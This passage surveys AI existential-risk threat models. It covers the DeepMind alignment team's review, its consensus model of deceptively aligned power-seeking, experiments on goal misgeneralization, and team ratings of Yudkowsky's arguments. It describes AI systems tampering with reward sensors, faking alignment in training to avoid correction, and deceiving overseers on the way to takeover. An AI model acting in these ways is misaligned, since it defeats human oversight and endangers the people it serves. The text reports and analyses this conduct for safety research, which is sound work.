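They gave the same classification to an account by Evan Hubinger, who asks what kind of system might produce perfect behaviour in training. He compares the developers to the Christian God, who wants people to follow the Bible, and the possible systems to three people who do. Jesus follows it because he understands it as well as God does, and Martin Luther because he cares about following it and studies it closely. Blaise Pascal doesn't care about it but behaves well to avoid hell. Since all three behave alike, feedback on their behaviour cannot select for one over another.

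Hubinger thinks training is most likely to produce a Pascal, a deceptive system that behaves well for the sake of its own long-term goals. Once a system understands its situation, training can produce this behavior by making its existing goals longer-term. He considers this an easier change than giving the system an accurate goal or a reliable way to look up what its developers want. He reaches the same conclusion if training always settles on the simplest solution, because some long-term goal will be simpler than the intended one. A deceptive system has to spend extra computation working out how to behave, but he expects simplicity to matter more than speed in large models.

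The DeepMind team replied that a system might understand its situation before it was highly competent, in which case Hubinger's order of events would be wrong. They also found it unclear how training would make a system's goals long-term.

Among the accounts of power-seeking systems, only the one by Michael Cohen and his co-authors rests on specification gaming alone. For example, an agent rewarded for keeping a room at a certain temperature learns about its reward through a sensor. The rewards it has seen could depend on the room's temperature or on the number the sensor shows. A sufficiently advanced agent could test both explanations by experiment, discover that its reward depends on the number, and tamper with the sensor.

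The DeepMind team thought Cohen had not justified the assumption that the agent tries to maximize reward, when it might have learned some other goal. They also found his argument that tampering would be catastrophic too brief. Cohen replied in the comments that whether the agent believes its reward depends on the room's temperature or on the sensor's reading is itself a question about which goal it learns. An agent convinced that the temperature mattered would leave the sensor alone. He also argued that tampering would be catastrophic because an agent that controls its reward can always use more energy to protect that control, and people need some of that energy to live. Cohen's paper explicitly assumes that the agent has no strong bias towards the temperature explanation, so the disagreement is largely about whether that assumption is realistic.

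### Catastrophe from many systems

An account belongs to the many-systems path if the harm comes from complicated interactions between AI systems that people depend on heavily and cannot easily stop using. The number of systems does not separate the two paths, because the DeepMind team expected every realistic catastrophe to involve more than one.

In Andrew Critch's story, companies that automate management drive out those that do not. The survivors trade with one another, then automate engineering and the rest of their work. They produce huge quantities of cheap goods by methods that even their own boards do not understand. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The order in which companies and jobs are automated makes no difference, because competition pushes all the companies to produce more. Critch therefore suggested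 looking for ways to change the competition, rather than focusing on technical faults in any one system.

The DeepMind team found this plausible because fossil fuel companies already behave similarly. The main weakness they listed was an objection from Critch's readers, who thought the danger would no longer be existential if each AI system reliably did what the people it served wanted. Critch replied that both alignment and cooperation matter, and that he saw the main problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment.

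Christiano's other story in *What failure looks like* concerns goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. AI makes any measurable goal easier to pursue, so the gap between the measure and what people want grows. For a while people notice this and choose better measures. Later the economy becomes too complicated for them to follow, and human intentions gradually stop determining where society goes.

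The authors doubted that the slow loss of control in Christiano's first story would lead to anything much worse than a society run by shareholders and corrupt officials. They also thought that people, perhaps with help from AI, might keep finding acceptable measures if no system was working against them. This second objection depends on reading the story as one without power-seeking AI. Christiano's later comments suggested that he had power-seeking in mind, but the authors analysed a version without it because many readers understood the story that way and because that version differed most from the other accounts. Christiano had presented his two stories as parts of one picture, in which the slow loss of control can turn into the sudden one.

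The full classification has two empty cells:

| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Cohen and co-authors | Carlsmith, Christiano (influence), Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
| Interaction of many systems | Critch, Christiano (measurement) | None | None |

None of the accounts in the review describes a catastrophe in which many systems interact and goal misgeneralization is part of the cause, though one is easy to imagine. Companies might train purchasing systems with good feedback while most suppliers are human, and the systems might learn to treat a supplier's acceptance of a price as a sign that the supplier can afford it. If AI systems later replaced the human suppliers and accepted ruinous prices without complaint, the purchasing systems could keep bargaining competently and together bankrupt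 the firms that everyone relied on.

The team said it would like to see accounts that fill the gap. It had not analysed the many-systems path very much, it said, and such catastrophes could have other technical causes. The empty cells are therefore weak evidence of how likely these catastrophes are.

### What the authors were judging

In response to Cohen's comments, one of the authors explained that they had judged each account by how well it helped them think of alignment research projects and choose between them, and he added a note saying so at the top of the review. So a weakness listed in the review is not always a reason to think an account is false. For example, the authors counted it as a strength of Cohen's paper that it makes few assumptions about how people will build AGI, and as a weakness that it says little about how they will do so. Cohen thought an argument was simply stronger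 if it held for many kinds of AI. The author agreed that this was partly a strength, but said it made research projects harder to choose.

Shah had explained in his slides that a researcher choosing a project needs an account of AGI that is plausible and also suggests what to fix. The idea of an AI that maximizes some measure of value suggests plenty of remedies, such as making it maximize less strongly or having it learn the measure from people's behaviour, but it gives no way to judge whether AGI will be like that. The idea of AGI as a very large language model is plausible but does not suggest what needs fixing.

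The DeepMind team noted that the five accounts in the most crowded cell would still hold if either of their two causes, flawed feedback and goal misgeneralization, were absent. Developers would therefore have to solve both problems to prevent the catastrophes these accounts describe.

The DeepMind team concluded that alignment researchers agree more about the source of the danger than their disputes suggest, but still disagree about how hard the problem is and what would count as a solution. Krakovna later wrote that she still endorsed the classification. But two people can accept the same account and give very different probabilities of catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimate was 5 per cent, for example, while Yudkowsky was nearly certain.

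The accounts are also less independent than they look in the table. Carlsmith thanks Christiano, Cotra, Hubinger, Ngo, Shah and Soares for their input on his report. They are all the other people in the review except Cohen and Critch. Shah also helped write the review. Carlsmith worried that the people he discussed these questions with most were heavily selected for being concerned about them.

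## The account the team judged most likely

After comparing the ten accounts in *Threat Model Literature Review*, the eight authors looked for one they all found plausible. They asked how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, if it did cause one. In their answer, the consensus threat model, developers train a large neural network with human feedback. The network comes to pursue a goal nobody intended, seeks power to achieve it, and behaves well enough in training that nobody notices.

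The team stated that this answer does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. A surveyor can say that if a house ever burns down, the wiring will probably be to blame, and still think a fire is very unlikely. The team also gave no probability for the model itself, and the most likely of several accounts can still have less than an even chance of being right.

The condition also affects how to read the individual claims, such as the claim that interpretability will be hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interpretability is equally likely to turn out hard or easy, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if it is hard and 2 per cent if it is easy. The chance that interpretability is hard and a catastrophe follows is then 10 per cent, and the chance that it is easy and a catastrophe follows is 1 per cent. Interpretability would therefore be hard in ten of every eleven catastrophes,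 even though the chance beforehand was only one in two. So someone can accept the consensus model and still be fairly hopeful about interpretability.

### The claims one by one

The original post uses black bullets for claims the whole group agreed on and white bullets for claims where members' views varied. All the white bullets begin with "perhaps".

| Part of the model | Claim | Within the group |
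|---|---|---|
| Development | Developers reach AGI by scaling up foundation models and fine-tuning them with RLHF | Agreed |
| Development | AGI needs few further fundamental innovations | Agreed |
| Risk | The main source of risk is a mix of specification gaming and, a bit more, goal misgeneralization | Agreed |
| Risk | A misaligned consequentialist arises and seeks power, and is misaligned mostly because of goal misgeneralization | Agreed |
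| Risk | It arises mainly during RLHF, not in the earlier training | Varied |
| Risk | People do not catch it, because it is deceptively aligned | Agreed |
| Risk | A scratchpad for memory and planning speeds this up | Varied |
| Risk | Important people do not understand the danger, and society responds inadequately to warning shots | Agreed |
| Risk | It is unclear who actually controls AI development | Varied |
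| Risk | Interpretability is hard | Agreed |

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on a broad range of data and then adapt to many uses. In his slides, Shah had asked that both halves of a threat model use the same notion of AGI, so that the system people are expected to build is also the one that causes the harm. The consensus model meets this condition because the danger comes from a foundation model that has been trained further with RLHF.

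The team used "misaligned consequentialist" to mean a looser version of Shah's program from the review, one that compares various plans instead of every possible plan. Some members thought such a system would arise mainly during RLHF, because the tasks in that stage benefit much more from planning than next-word prediction does. A model can often predict the next word of a recipe without planning, but it needs a plan to organize a conference.

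The team treated deceptive alignment as a consequence of power-seeking, since a power-seeking model can avoid correction by behaving well in training. On this account, deception requires situational awareness but no separate cause.

A scratchpad is a space where a model writes down intermediate steps and reads them back. A language model does limited computation for each word it produces, but it can use these notes to carry a long plan from one step to the next. Some of the team thought scratchpads would bring deceptive alignment sooner.

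The last claims explain why nobody steps in. A warning shot is an incident or experiment that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic. The team expected an inadequate response to warning shots about planning, deceptive alignment and strategic awareness, which is roughly an AI system's understanding of how it could gain and use power. The assumption that a catastrophe occurs affects these claims most, because people who understood the warnings and acted on them would probably have prevented it.

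The authors wanted enough detail to be useful, but knew that each extra detail could be wrong or distract from the essentials.

### Two causes with different weights

In the team's model, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization together lead to misaligned power-seeking. The team gave goal misgeneralization slightly more weight as a source of risk overall, and much more weight as the reason the power-seeking system has the wrong goal. A common summary of the model leaves out this difference in weight.

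Both claims can be true of the same system. Suppose raters often reward answers that are confident but wrong. The model learns that misleading people earns reward and gets better at it, which is specification gaming. On other tasks the raters make no mistakes, but the model still learns the goal of finishing tasks by any means, because only acceptable means were available in training. Outside training, it pursues that goal in ways nobody intended.

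The team also emphasized goal misgeneralization partly because it judged feedback by a system's outputs and not its motives. Under this test, if a deceptively aligned system behaves well throughout training, its later misbehavior counts as goal misgeneralization. The team's view that the system would probably be deceptive therefore largely determined which of the two causes it would emphasize more.

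The difference matters for research, because better ratings would not expose a system whose outputs in training are already good.

### Experiments on goal misgeneralization

Shah and colleagues had published their experiments on goal misgeneralization four weeks earlier. In the coloured-spheres experiment, the correct order changed at random between episodes, but the guide always went in the correct order, so following the guide was an excellent strategy.

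The researchers contrasted the agent's later failure, when it followed a misleading guide, with an ordinary breakdown. When they turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map and achieved very little. With the misleading guide, it moved as skilfully as before but pursued the wrong goal.

The language-model experiment used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers did not train it further. They put ten sample dialogues in its prompt, each about a sum with exactly two unknown letters. Gopher also handled sums with one or three unknown letters, so it had learned more than a fixed script. But the samples fitted two rules equally well, "ask for whatever you do not know" and "always ask something first", so they did not rule out needless questions about sums with no letters.

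Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) had reported a similar failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play a platform video game in which it earned reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still jumping over obstacles. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

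The agent in another of their games came closer to power-seeking. It earned reward by opening chests, each of which required a key. The training levels had more chests than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In new levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use, because it had learned to value a useful resource for its own sake.

Even this agent did not seek power in the sense the consensus model requires. That model needs a system that pursues some other goal and sees for itself that power would help. The agent collected keys because training had rewarded it for doing so, and the experiment gives no reason to think it had worked out that keys would help it later. None of these agents hid anything from the researchers or knew that it was in training. Their goals were also modest, since more computers or money would do little to help an agent reach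 the end of a level.

The experiments show that goal misgeneralization happens, but they are weak evidence of how often, because the researchers chose tasks in which two goals would look the same in training. More varied training, the remedy that worked for the coin, may not work against deceptive alignment. It helps when the wrong goal leads to visibly wrong behaviour in some of the new cases, but a deceptively aligned system would behave well in those too, as long as it recognized them as training.

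Krakovna, who co-wrote the review, called the evidence for specification gaming strong in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. It included more than 70 examples from AI systems, as well as cases from human institutions. With language models, though, she thought it was a matter of judgement whether a given case was specification gaming or just a lack of ability. She considered the evidence for goal misgeneralization weaker.

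The consensus model relies most on goal misgeneralization, the cause with less evidence. Specification gaming happens on the training data, where developers are looking, so they find many examples and can correct them. Goal misgeneralization appears only when conditions change, so it is harder to find in advance and more likely to survive until a system is powerful. This may explain why there is less evidence for it, but evidence would also be scarce if goal misgeneralization hardly ever occurred.

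Krakovna had more basic doubts about whether language models pursue goals at all. She found the theoretical arguments inconclusive and, when interviewed before the reasoning models of late 2024, had seen no convincing evidence of goal pursuit in language models. She thought it might not come naturally to them, although a model that can imitate people can also imitate a person with a goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which covered experiments, conceptual arguments and expert opinion, found the evidence on extreme forms of misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive". Researchers have since observed deception in much stronger language models, which is more direct evidence about the consensus model than the behavior of agents that run past coins.

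### Whether catastrophe requires deliberate deception

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote in the comments that he was surprised people still thought a scheming system was the most likely cause of catastrophe. He found Christiano's story about measurable goals much more plausible as the default. RLHF already rewards a model for deceiving people whenever its raters prefer a pleasing falsehood to an unwelcome truth, even if the model doesn't plan or seek power. Wentworth considered the scheming story plausible enough that he would want to be nearly certain it would not come true before building an AGI. But he thought a story with fewer assumptions was more likely, since a disaster could happen without the extra ones.

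Another participant asked how deception alone could end in catastrophe, since a language model that wanted to deceive everyone it talked to would mislead some people but have no larger plan. Wentworth replied that companies will put AI in charge of large parts of the economy because it is profitable, and that these systems will change the world faster than people can react. He argued that systems that deceive people in ways that gain power will tend to make more money, whether or not they intend it, and that the market will select them just as it selects profitable companies. The other participant accepted that specification gaming alone could cause a catastrophe under the wrong social conditions.

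Shah replied to Wentworth, speaking only for himself. He expected AI systems that could think about deceiving people to come well before systems powerful enough to wipe out humanity without thinking about people at all. Suppose an early system has a goal people would dislike and runs in a data centre they can switch off. If it never considers deceiving them, some of its plans will involve asking them for help, and they will find out and stop it. To cause a catastrophe, the system has to deceive them. Even a system that nobody could switch off would probably think about people, because they might build another AI to oppose it.

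He guessed that a catastrophe from misaligned AI was 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not, which is a probability of about 95 per cent. Like the consensus model, the figure applies only if a catastrophe happens and doesn't measure how likely one is.

Shah also disagreed that the account with the fewest assumptions was the best one. The account with the fewest is "doom happens", which is useless to anyone trying to prevent it. He wanted each added detail to keep most of the account's probability and give researchers something to work on. He thought explicit deception did both. If a system is deceiving its developers, it "knows" that they did not intend what it is doing, and researchers can look for ways to extract that knowledge. This seemed more manageable to him than working out all of human values and building them into a machine.

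Wentworth's argument from simplicity does not show that catastrophe without scheming is more probable than catastrophe with it. A story that leaves open whether the system schemes is at least as probable as one that requires scheming, because it includes the scheming cases. Shah's odds instead compare catastrophe with scheming to catastrophe without it, and judging which is more probable requires evidence about how AI systems will behave.

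Shah also considered the reply that preventing deliberate deception would not avert catastrophe, because the other kind would follow anyway. He thought this unlikely, and said that evidence for it was the main thing that could change his mind. Suppose, for illustration, that the total chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI were 21 per cent. His odds would then give 20 per cent to deliberate deception and 1 per cent to everything else. But a world that prevented deliberate deception would still have an economy full of AI and could later suffer the disaster Wentworth described, in which case the 1 per cent would understate the remaining danger.

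Wentworth suggested two deeper sources of the disagreement. The first was how capable an AI must be to take over, and he thought the threshold was fairly low. He compared two people who dislike a law. One organizes a small protest at a university, while the other finds the exact official responsible for the law, or a precedent that would support a lawsuit. Wentworth thought an AI about as far ahead of the second person as the second is ahead of the first could probably take over if copies were cheap. Shah thought this was roughly right but did not see how it affected their dispute.

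The second was the kind of thinking that produces deception. People mostly deceive others by first deceiving themselves, or by instinctively behaving better when someone is watching. Wentworth expected RLHF to produce such habits, especially if developers also trained the system against a detector for deceptive thoughts. A researcher who searched the system for the thought "I must hide this from them" might find nothing, because training would have shaped how it thinks without giving it that thought.

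Shah found this plausible too, but still expected researchers to be able to notice the problem by analysing the AI and extracting what it knows. He proposed dropping the phrase "explicitly thinking" and asking only whether the system at some point computes a reason to prefer the deceptive action, and then acts on it. Wentworth answered that intelligent systems save effort by never considering most of the worse options, so there might be no comparison to find. Both agreed this was not central. Another commenter pointed out that people make different predictions when they have to bet than when they are chatting, which suggests that self-deception also leaves traces. Wentworth accepted that it could be detected in principle, but said this would require looking for something more general than thoughts about deceiving people, and that no current alignment work based on existing methods seemed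 on track to find either.

By the end, the two agreed more than the odds of 20 to 1 would suggest. Both expected trained systems to mislead people, and they differed mainly over whether this would be visible in a system's internals. Shah's broader definition of scheming covers many of the habits Wentworth had in mind, so some catastrophes that Wentworth would say involved no scheming could count in Shah's favor.

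Another reader observed that the team had excluded catastrophes caused mainly by bad human decisions before looking for the most likely one. This reader added that deploying an AGI that plans purely to maximize a simple metric would itself be a very poor decision. The team therefore chose its consensus model only from catastrophes with a mainly technical cause, so the choice cannot show that these are more likely than catastrophes caused mainly by bad decisions.

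### The development model and later AI systems

The development model is easier to check than the rest because it concerns how companies build AI, and it partly described existing practice. By November 2022 OpenAI had used RLHF to make its language models follow instructions, and researchers had shown that models solve harder problems when they write out the intermediate steps. The team bet that these methods would take developers most of the way to AGI.

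RLHF became standard soon afterwards. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, on 30 November 2022, four weeks after the review. The scratchpad took longer to become central. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to reason. Other companies, including Google, released their own reasoning models within months.

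The authors did not mention the kind of reward that made these models possible. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model R1. An experimental version, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained language model and earned reward for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Simple rules checked both, so no person had to rate the answers. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, its accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training. Without being shown how, it also wrote longer chains of reasoning and began to go back over its earlier steps.

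DeepSeek used simple rules rather than a neural network to judge the model's answers because it had found that a model could learn to exploit a neural network judge during long training. Such exploitation is specification gaming, and automatic checks reduce it only where a correct answer is easy to recognize. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a stage that rewarded the model for being helpful and harmless according to human preferences, but much of the model's new ability came from sources other than human feedback.

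Members of the group differed on whether a misaligned consequentialist would arise mainly during RLHF. The group's reason for thinking it would was that RLHF tasks reward planning. Training on long problems with automatically checked answers rewards planning at least as much, and no rater reads the intermediate steps. The same reasoning therefore applies to this kind of training, although the claim is about RLHF.

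The agreed claim that AGI needs few fundamental innovations is harder to judge. When a reader asked whether the team knew what was still missing, a team member answered that they would be unlikely to write about such ideas in public, but roughly believed that continued scaling, with some engineering to keep everything working, would eventually lead to transformative AI. Reasoning models fit this view fairly well, since they combine large pretrained networks, reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning, all of which existed in 2022. Someone who counts large-scale training on checked answers as a fundamental innovation could still say that the team missed one. The team never said how many innovations would count as "many", so a few unexpected ones would not disprove the claim.

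The scratchpad also lets developers read the plans a model writes down, which is much easier than working them out from the numbers inside a network. They can rely on that text only if the model's real reasons appear in it. The consensus model does not include this effect. Some of the team had expected the scratchpad to hasten deceptive alignment by helping a system to plan.

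## How eight team members rated Yudkowsky's 43 arguments

Three months before the review appeared, eight members of the alignment team rated each argument on Yudkowsky's list as agree, mostly agree, unclear, mostly disagree or disagree. They wanted to know which arguments worried them most and what that meant for their work. They largely accepted that a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity. They objected most to his view that somebody has to perform a pivotal act, and to parts of his assessment of the field.

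### What the respondents rated

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives each argument a short label and a summary of a sentence or two, usually copied from the parts Yudkowsky had put in bold. All eight respondents had read the full list at some point, but when rating the arguments, some looked at the originals and others at the summaries. The team apologized for misrepresentations that it thought were inevitable.

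Some of the summaries contain two claims. Argument 22, for example, is that general intelligence has a simple core and alignment doesn't, so a respondent who believed only the first half had no obvious rating to give. The label for argument 42 is "there's no plan", but its summary is that a world that will survive would probably have a plan by now. One respondent disagreed on the grounds that either a plan exists or many surviving worlds don't have one. Those are different opinions about the state of the field, and readers can't tell them apart from the rating alone.

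The team sorted each row of ratings from agreement to disagreement, so outside readers cannot trace one person's ratings across the arguments. The comments come with 106 ratings, less than a third of the 344 that eight people would give to 43 arguments. Respondents agreed or mostly agreed in 55 of these, were unsure in 26, and disagreed or mostly disagreed in 25. They agreed more often than they disagreed on interpretability (16 ratings to 3), but less often on the state of the field (2 to 5).

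These counts probably understate the agreement, because people who simply agreed had less reason to comment. Nobody commented on arguments 18, 28 or 36, which are all among the nine with the most agreement. Argument 16 is also among the nine, but its only comment came from someone who rated it unclear.

Krakovna had hoped other groups would run the same survey. A few people asked her for the template, but as far as she knew, nobody used it. Without comparable ratings from MIRI, another company or machine learning researchers outside the safety field, there is no way to tell whether the eight DeepMind raters were unusual.

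### Where the respondents agreed

The team listed the nine arguments with the most agreement, the four with the most disagreement and the sixteen most controversial among the respondents. It gave no cut-off for any list, and fourteen arguments are on none of them. The table sorts all 43 by the steps Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on.

| Part of Yudkowsky's case | Most agreement | Most disagreement | Most controversial | On no list |
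|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AGI could overpower humanity | 1, 2 | None | None | None |
| Alignment from safe training does not carry over | 14, 16, 18 | None | 13, 17, 21, 22 | 10, 11, 12, 19, 20 |
| Corrigibility fails | 23 | 24 | None | None |
| Inspection cannot make up the difference | 28 | None | 30, 32, 33 | 25, 26, 27, 29, 31 |
| No weak system or agreement stops rival developers | None | 6 | 4, 5, 7 | None |
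| The field is failing | None | 39, 42 | 38, 41, 43 | 37, 40 |
| Other arguments | 8, 36 | None | 9, 15, 35 | 3, 34 |

The respondents agreed most with Yudkowsky on the first step. One thought argument 1, that AI will not stop at human ability or learn as slowly as people do, might be a major source of disagreement with the wider machine learning community. On argument 2, another thought an AI that could only exchange text with people could probably take over if many of them tended to defer to its advice and nobody was very careful. This respondent doubted it would happen the way Yudkowsky had in mind. A third pointed out that the argument depends heavily on the system having "sufficiently high" cognitive powers.

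The fifth step received the least support. None of its four arguments was widely accepted, and most objections were about the idea of a pivotal act and the chances of cooperation. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on all five steps, so a respondent could accept most of the technical arguments and still think that people will probably survive.

### Accepting a statement and rejecting its implication

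Argument 3, that there is only one critical attempt, is on none of the three lists, although Yudkowsky attributed most of the danger to it. All four respondents who commented on it mostly agreed, but with reservations. Two called it misleading. A third thought a failed attempt at alignment might not be quite as irrecoverable as running a system with no alignment. This respondent added that the argument is true by definition if "dangerous" just means that failure leads to extinction. The fourth thought success on the first critical attempt might depend heavily on keeping capabilities low until developers had got alignment right.

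Argument 14 is that some problems may not appear until an AI could already do fatal harm. It is one of the nine arguments that respondents agreed with most, but neither of the two who commented on it thought it a reason for despair. One called it "misleadingly true", because researchers can create analogous problems before the first critical attempt. The other saw no reason why researchers could not usefully study such problems in safe settings. A respondent who was unsure about the related argument 13 gave goal misgeneralization as an example of a problem that researchers can look for in weaker systems. The agent that followed the wrong guide around the coloured spheres is one such case. Yudkowsky doubted that fixes for such examples would still work on the real problem.

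The same pattern produced the opposite rating for argument 24. Yudkowsky distinguished two ways to build a safe AGI. One is a "sovereign", which needs no correction and acts on its own understanding of what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The other is a corrigible system, which may have imperfect goals but lets people correct it. He thought neither would work, for different reasons, and that researchers hid this from themselves by being vague about which one they were attempting.

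The three respondents who commented agreed that the two approaches differ and that confusing them would be a mistake. But they did not think this was happening much, and one wasn't sure whom Yudkowsky was accusing. Two also rejected the suggestion that neither approach could work. The team said it was trying to build corrigible systems, not sovereigns. It expected that the difficulties could be overcome, especially if developers could avoid building systems that pursue outcomes without limit.

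Respondents accepted a premise of both argument 14 and argument 24 but rejected its implications. Yet argument 14 is on the list of most agreement and argument 24 is on the list of most disagreement, partly because the summary of argument 24 includes the claim that both approaches are unsolvable. The ratings also depended on whether a respondent was scoring the sentence itself or the case it was meant to support.

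The team noticed this problem and wrote that it should have collected separate scores for agreement with each statement and agreement with its implications for risk. It thought the single score had pushed many ratings towards "mostly agree", "unclear" and "mostly disagree". A respondent who thought a statement was entirely true but harmless could have chosen "mostly agree", as could one who had small doubts about it but found it frightening. Some of the apparent controversy may also come from people using the scale differently. Agreement with the nine highest-rated arguments therefore does not show that the team accepted their implications for risk, and the ratings cannot be turned into a probability of catastrophe.

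### Christiano's reply to the list

Two of the respondents who called argument 3 misleading did not explain why. They referred readers to the first item in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply by Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center. It lists 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky and 27 of disagreement, most of them without much argument.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky on several pessimistic points. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and irreversibly take control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup that left people little opportunity to resist. He expected the world to become unrecognizable within years, possibly months, after AI began to have a large impact. He also doubted that people would rise to the challenge, and the response to COVID had made him more doubtful.

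He first objected that people can learn from failures before the critical attempt. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they could not yet meet, and theoretical questions that they could not yet answer. All of these allow ordinary trial and error. But he thought nothing forced a company to do this work, because it could probably build valuable products without solving alignment. He concluded that having only one critical attempt makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

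A reader of the reply suggested a position in between. Even if researchers learned everything they could from experiments, they might prevent only the most embarrassing failures, and others that nobody could have prepared for might still appear once systems became dangerous. How much this matters depends on how common such surprises are and how long people have to run dangerous systems before AI can finish the alignment research for them.

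Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's point that some problems will show up only after AI systems learn to deceive their developers, saying that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die of that problem and the later ones make no difference, but if they succeed, they can see the later ones and work on them. The hidden problems therefore have little effect on the overall chance of success. This argument holds only if researchers have enough time after solving deception to deal with the later problems.

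Christiano preferred to compare training to animal breeding rather than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thought humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to be corrected would quite likely have both qualities across the whole present range of human behaviour. He thought it plausible that the breeding would eventually fail, but that if the smartest of the friendly humans ran it carefully, this would happen at a level far beyond current human abilities.

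Another respondent cited the reply by number in a comment on argument 35. In that argument, Yudkowsky claims that a group of sufficiently intelligent AI systems will probably act as a single agent, even if people try to set them against one another. If so, this could undermine debate, in which two systems point out each other's errors to a human judge. The respondent rated the argument unclear, but would have disagreed with it if Yudkowsky meant it to apply to debate.

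Christiano had pointed out that debate need not rely on what the systems want. Training can keep searching until it finds a system that raises compelling objections to another system's proposals. To show that debate fails, Yudkowsky would have to establish both that the systems want to cooperate and that training cannot select ones that compete well. Christiano said he might have misread the argument. Another respondent agreed with Yudkowsky and found it hard to imagine very intelligent systems playing any game that people intended.

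Elsewhere, respondents made points like Christiano's without citing him. On argument 20, that human raters make predictable errors, one wrote that a major hope is to make the overseer smarter than the model, so that the model cannot easily exploit the overseer's errors. Christiano was likewise most optimistic about a reward that becomes smarter alongside the system being trained. On argument 11, that nobody can train a system safely and then use it to save the world, one respondent thought debate combined with interpretability might make this possible if the combination succeeded. Christiano expected developers to train systems on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, so that no system would need millions of attempts at the dangerous task.

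The similarities don't prove that Christiano persuaded anyone. One of his readers had privately listed disagreements with Yudkowsky before seeing Christiano's list, and found that the two overlapped a good deal.

Christiano's general complaint was that Yudkowsky raised good considerations but then made claims far more confident than his arguments could support. For example, Christiano thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that accepts shutdown was little evidence that nobody could find one, because society had spent very little effort on alignment. One respondent made the same complaint about argument 19, the claim that developers have no known way to aim a system at things in the world instead of at its inputs. The respondent agreed that nobody had a principled method, but added that there were no great examples of failure either and that high confidence that it would not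 work seemed unjustified.

### Whether the field is failing

In his last seven arguments, Yudkowsky explains why he did not expect people to solve alignment in time. The respondents did not widely agree with any of them, and two are among the four they rejected most.

In argument 39, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know how to teach people to notice fatal difficulties without having someone argue them into it. The team called this ability "security mindset". One respondent was unsure how to rate the argument because Yudkowsky had not claimed that other people lacked the ability or that nobody else could teach it. Another disagreed strongly, finding it "wild to imagine" that a field can progress only if each researcher has come up with all the arguments alone, since every existing field is a counterexample. Most of the team agreed with this objection. The rating therefore reflects the respondents'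 opinion of what Yudkowsky seemed to imply, and he could still be right that he did not know how to teach the skill.

Argument 41 is that nobody becomes a core alignment researcher by reading the list, because a core researcher has to be able to write it. One respondent had often written down the arguments they agreed with from the list, and thought it added little unless it shocked people into action. Christiano said much the same. He pointed to a report by his organization that described at least ten difficulties as severe as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. About half of the difficulties in the report were not in the list.

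The disagreement about argument 42 is partly about what counts as a plan. The team did not think survival requires the kind of plan it took Yudkowsky to mean. Christiano agreed, and thought Yudkowsky had no clear picture of what successful plans look like. But he also admitted that no current plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. He wrote that if the problem turned out to be severe and came on quickly, people would be much better off starting with something that at least looked workable on paper. Christiano thus concedes much of Yudkowsky's point for worlds where Yudkowsky is right about everything else.

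On the remaining arguments, one respondent rejected the claim that people are optimistic until something goes wrong, citing drug regulators and overprotective parents. Two could not say whether the field neglected the most serious problems, because that depends on who counts as part of it. Another responded to the claim that paying geniuses from other subjects would not produce good alignment work by asking what anyone had tried.

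The respondents worked in the field Yudkowsky was criticizing. They knew far more about its research than most people, but they had a personal stake in believing that research was useful. Their opinions on these seven arguments therefore deserve less weight than their opinions on how neural networks learn.

### What the 10 to 50 per cent figure measures

The survey had no question about the probability of catastrophe. The usual figure for the team comes from a comment by Krakovna on a guide to the field, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). Larsen and Lifland had charted how hard each organization thought alignment was, based on their own impression of something like the median view of its leaders, and had invited corrections.

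Krakovna replied that DeepMind's alignment staff belonged in the "fairly hard" group, at 10 to 50 per cent. This was her rough judgement of her colleagues' views, using a category that outsiders had defined. It isn't an average of individual estimates, and it has no date attached. The range is wide, including both people who give humanity a 90 per cent chance of survival and people who think the odds are even.

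The chart used the probability of catastrophe as an approximate measure of how difficult alignment is, but that probability also depends on what companies and governments do. A careless company may skip alignment even if it is easy, and governments may prevent anyone from building an AGI even if alignment is very hard. Lifland put his own probability of catastrophe at about 45 per cent, which would place him in the same group as DeepMind. Larsen, who accepted most of the arguments on Yudkowsky's list, put it at about 70 per cent.

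### The questions that divided the team

From the most controversial arguments, the team drew up a list of cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would settle much of a disagreement:

- How powerful does a system or plan need to be to save the world?
- Is global cooperation so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work?
- Will developers know how capable their models are?
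- Will capabilities increase smoothly?
- Will AI systems become useful for alignment and cooperation before or after they become capable of advanced deception?
- Does training tend strongly towards consequentialist reasoning, and how hard will it be to avoid systems that take it to extremes?
- How much extra does it cost to make an AGI aligned?

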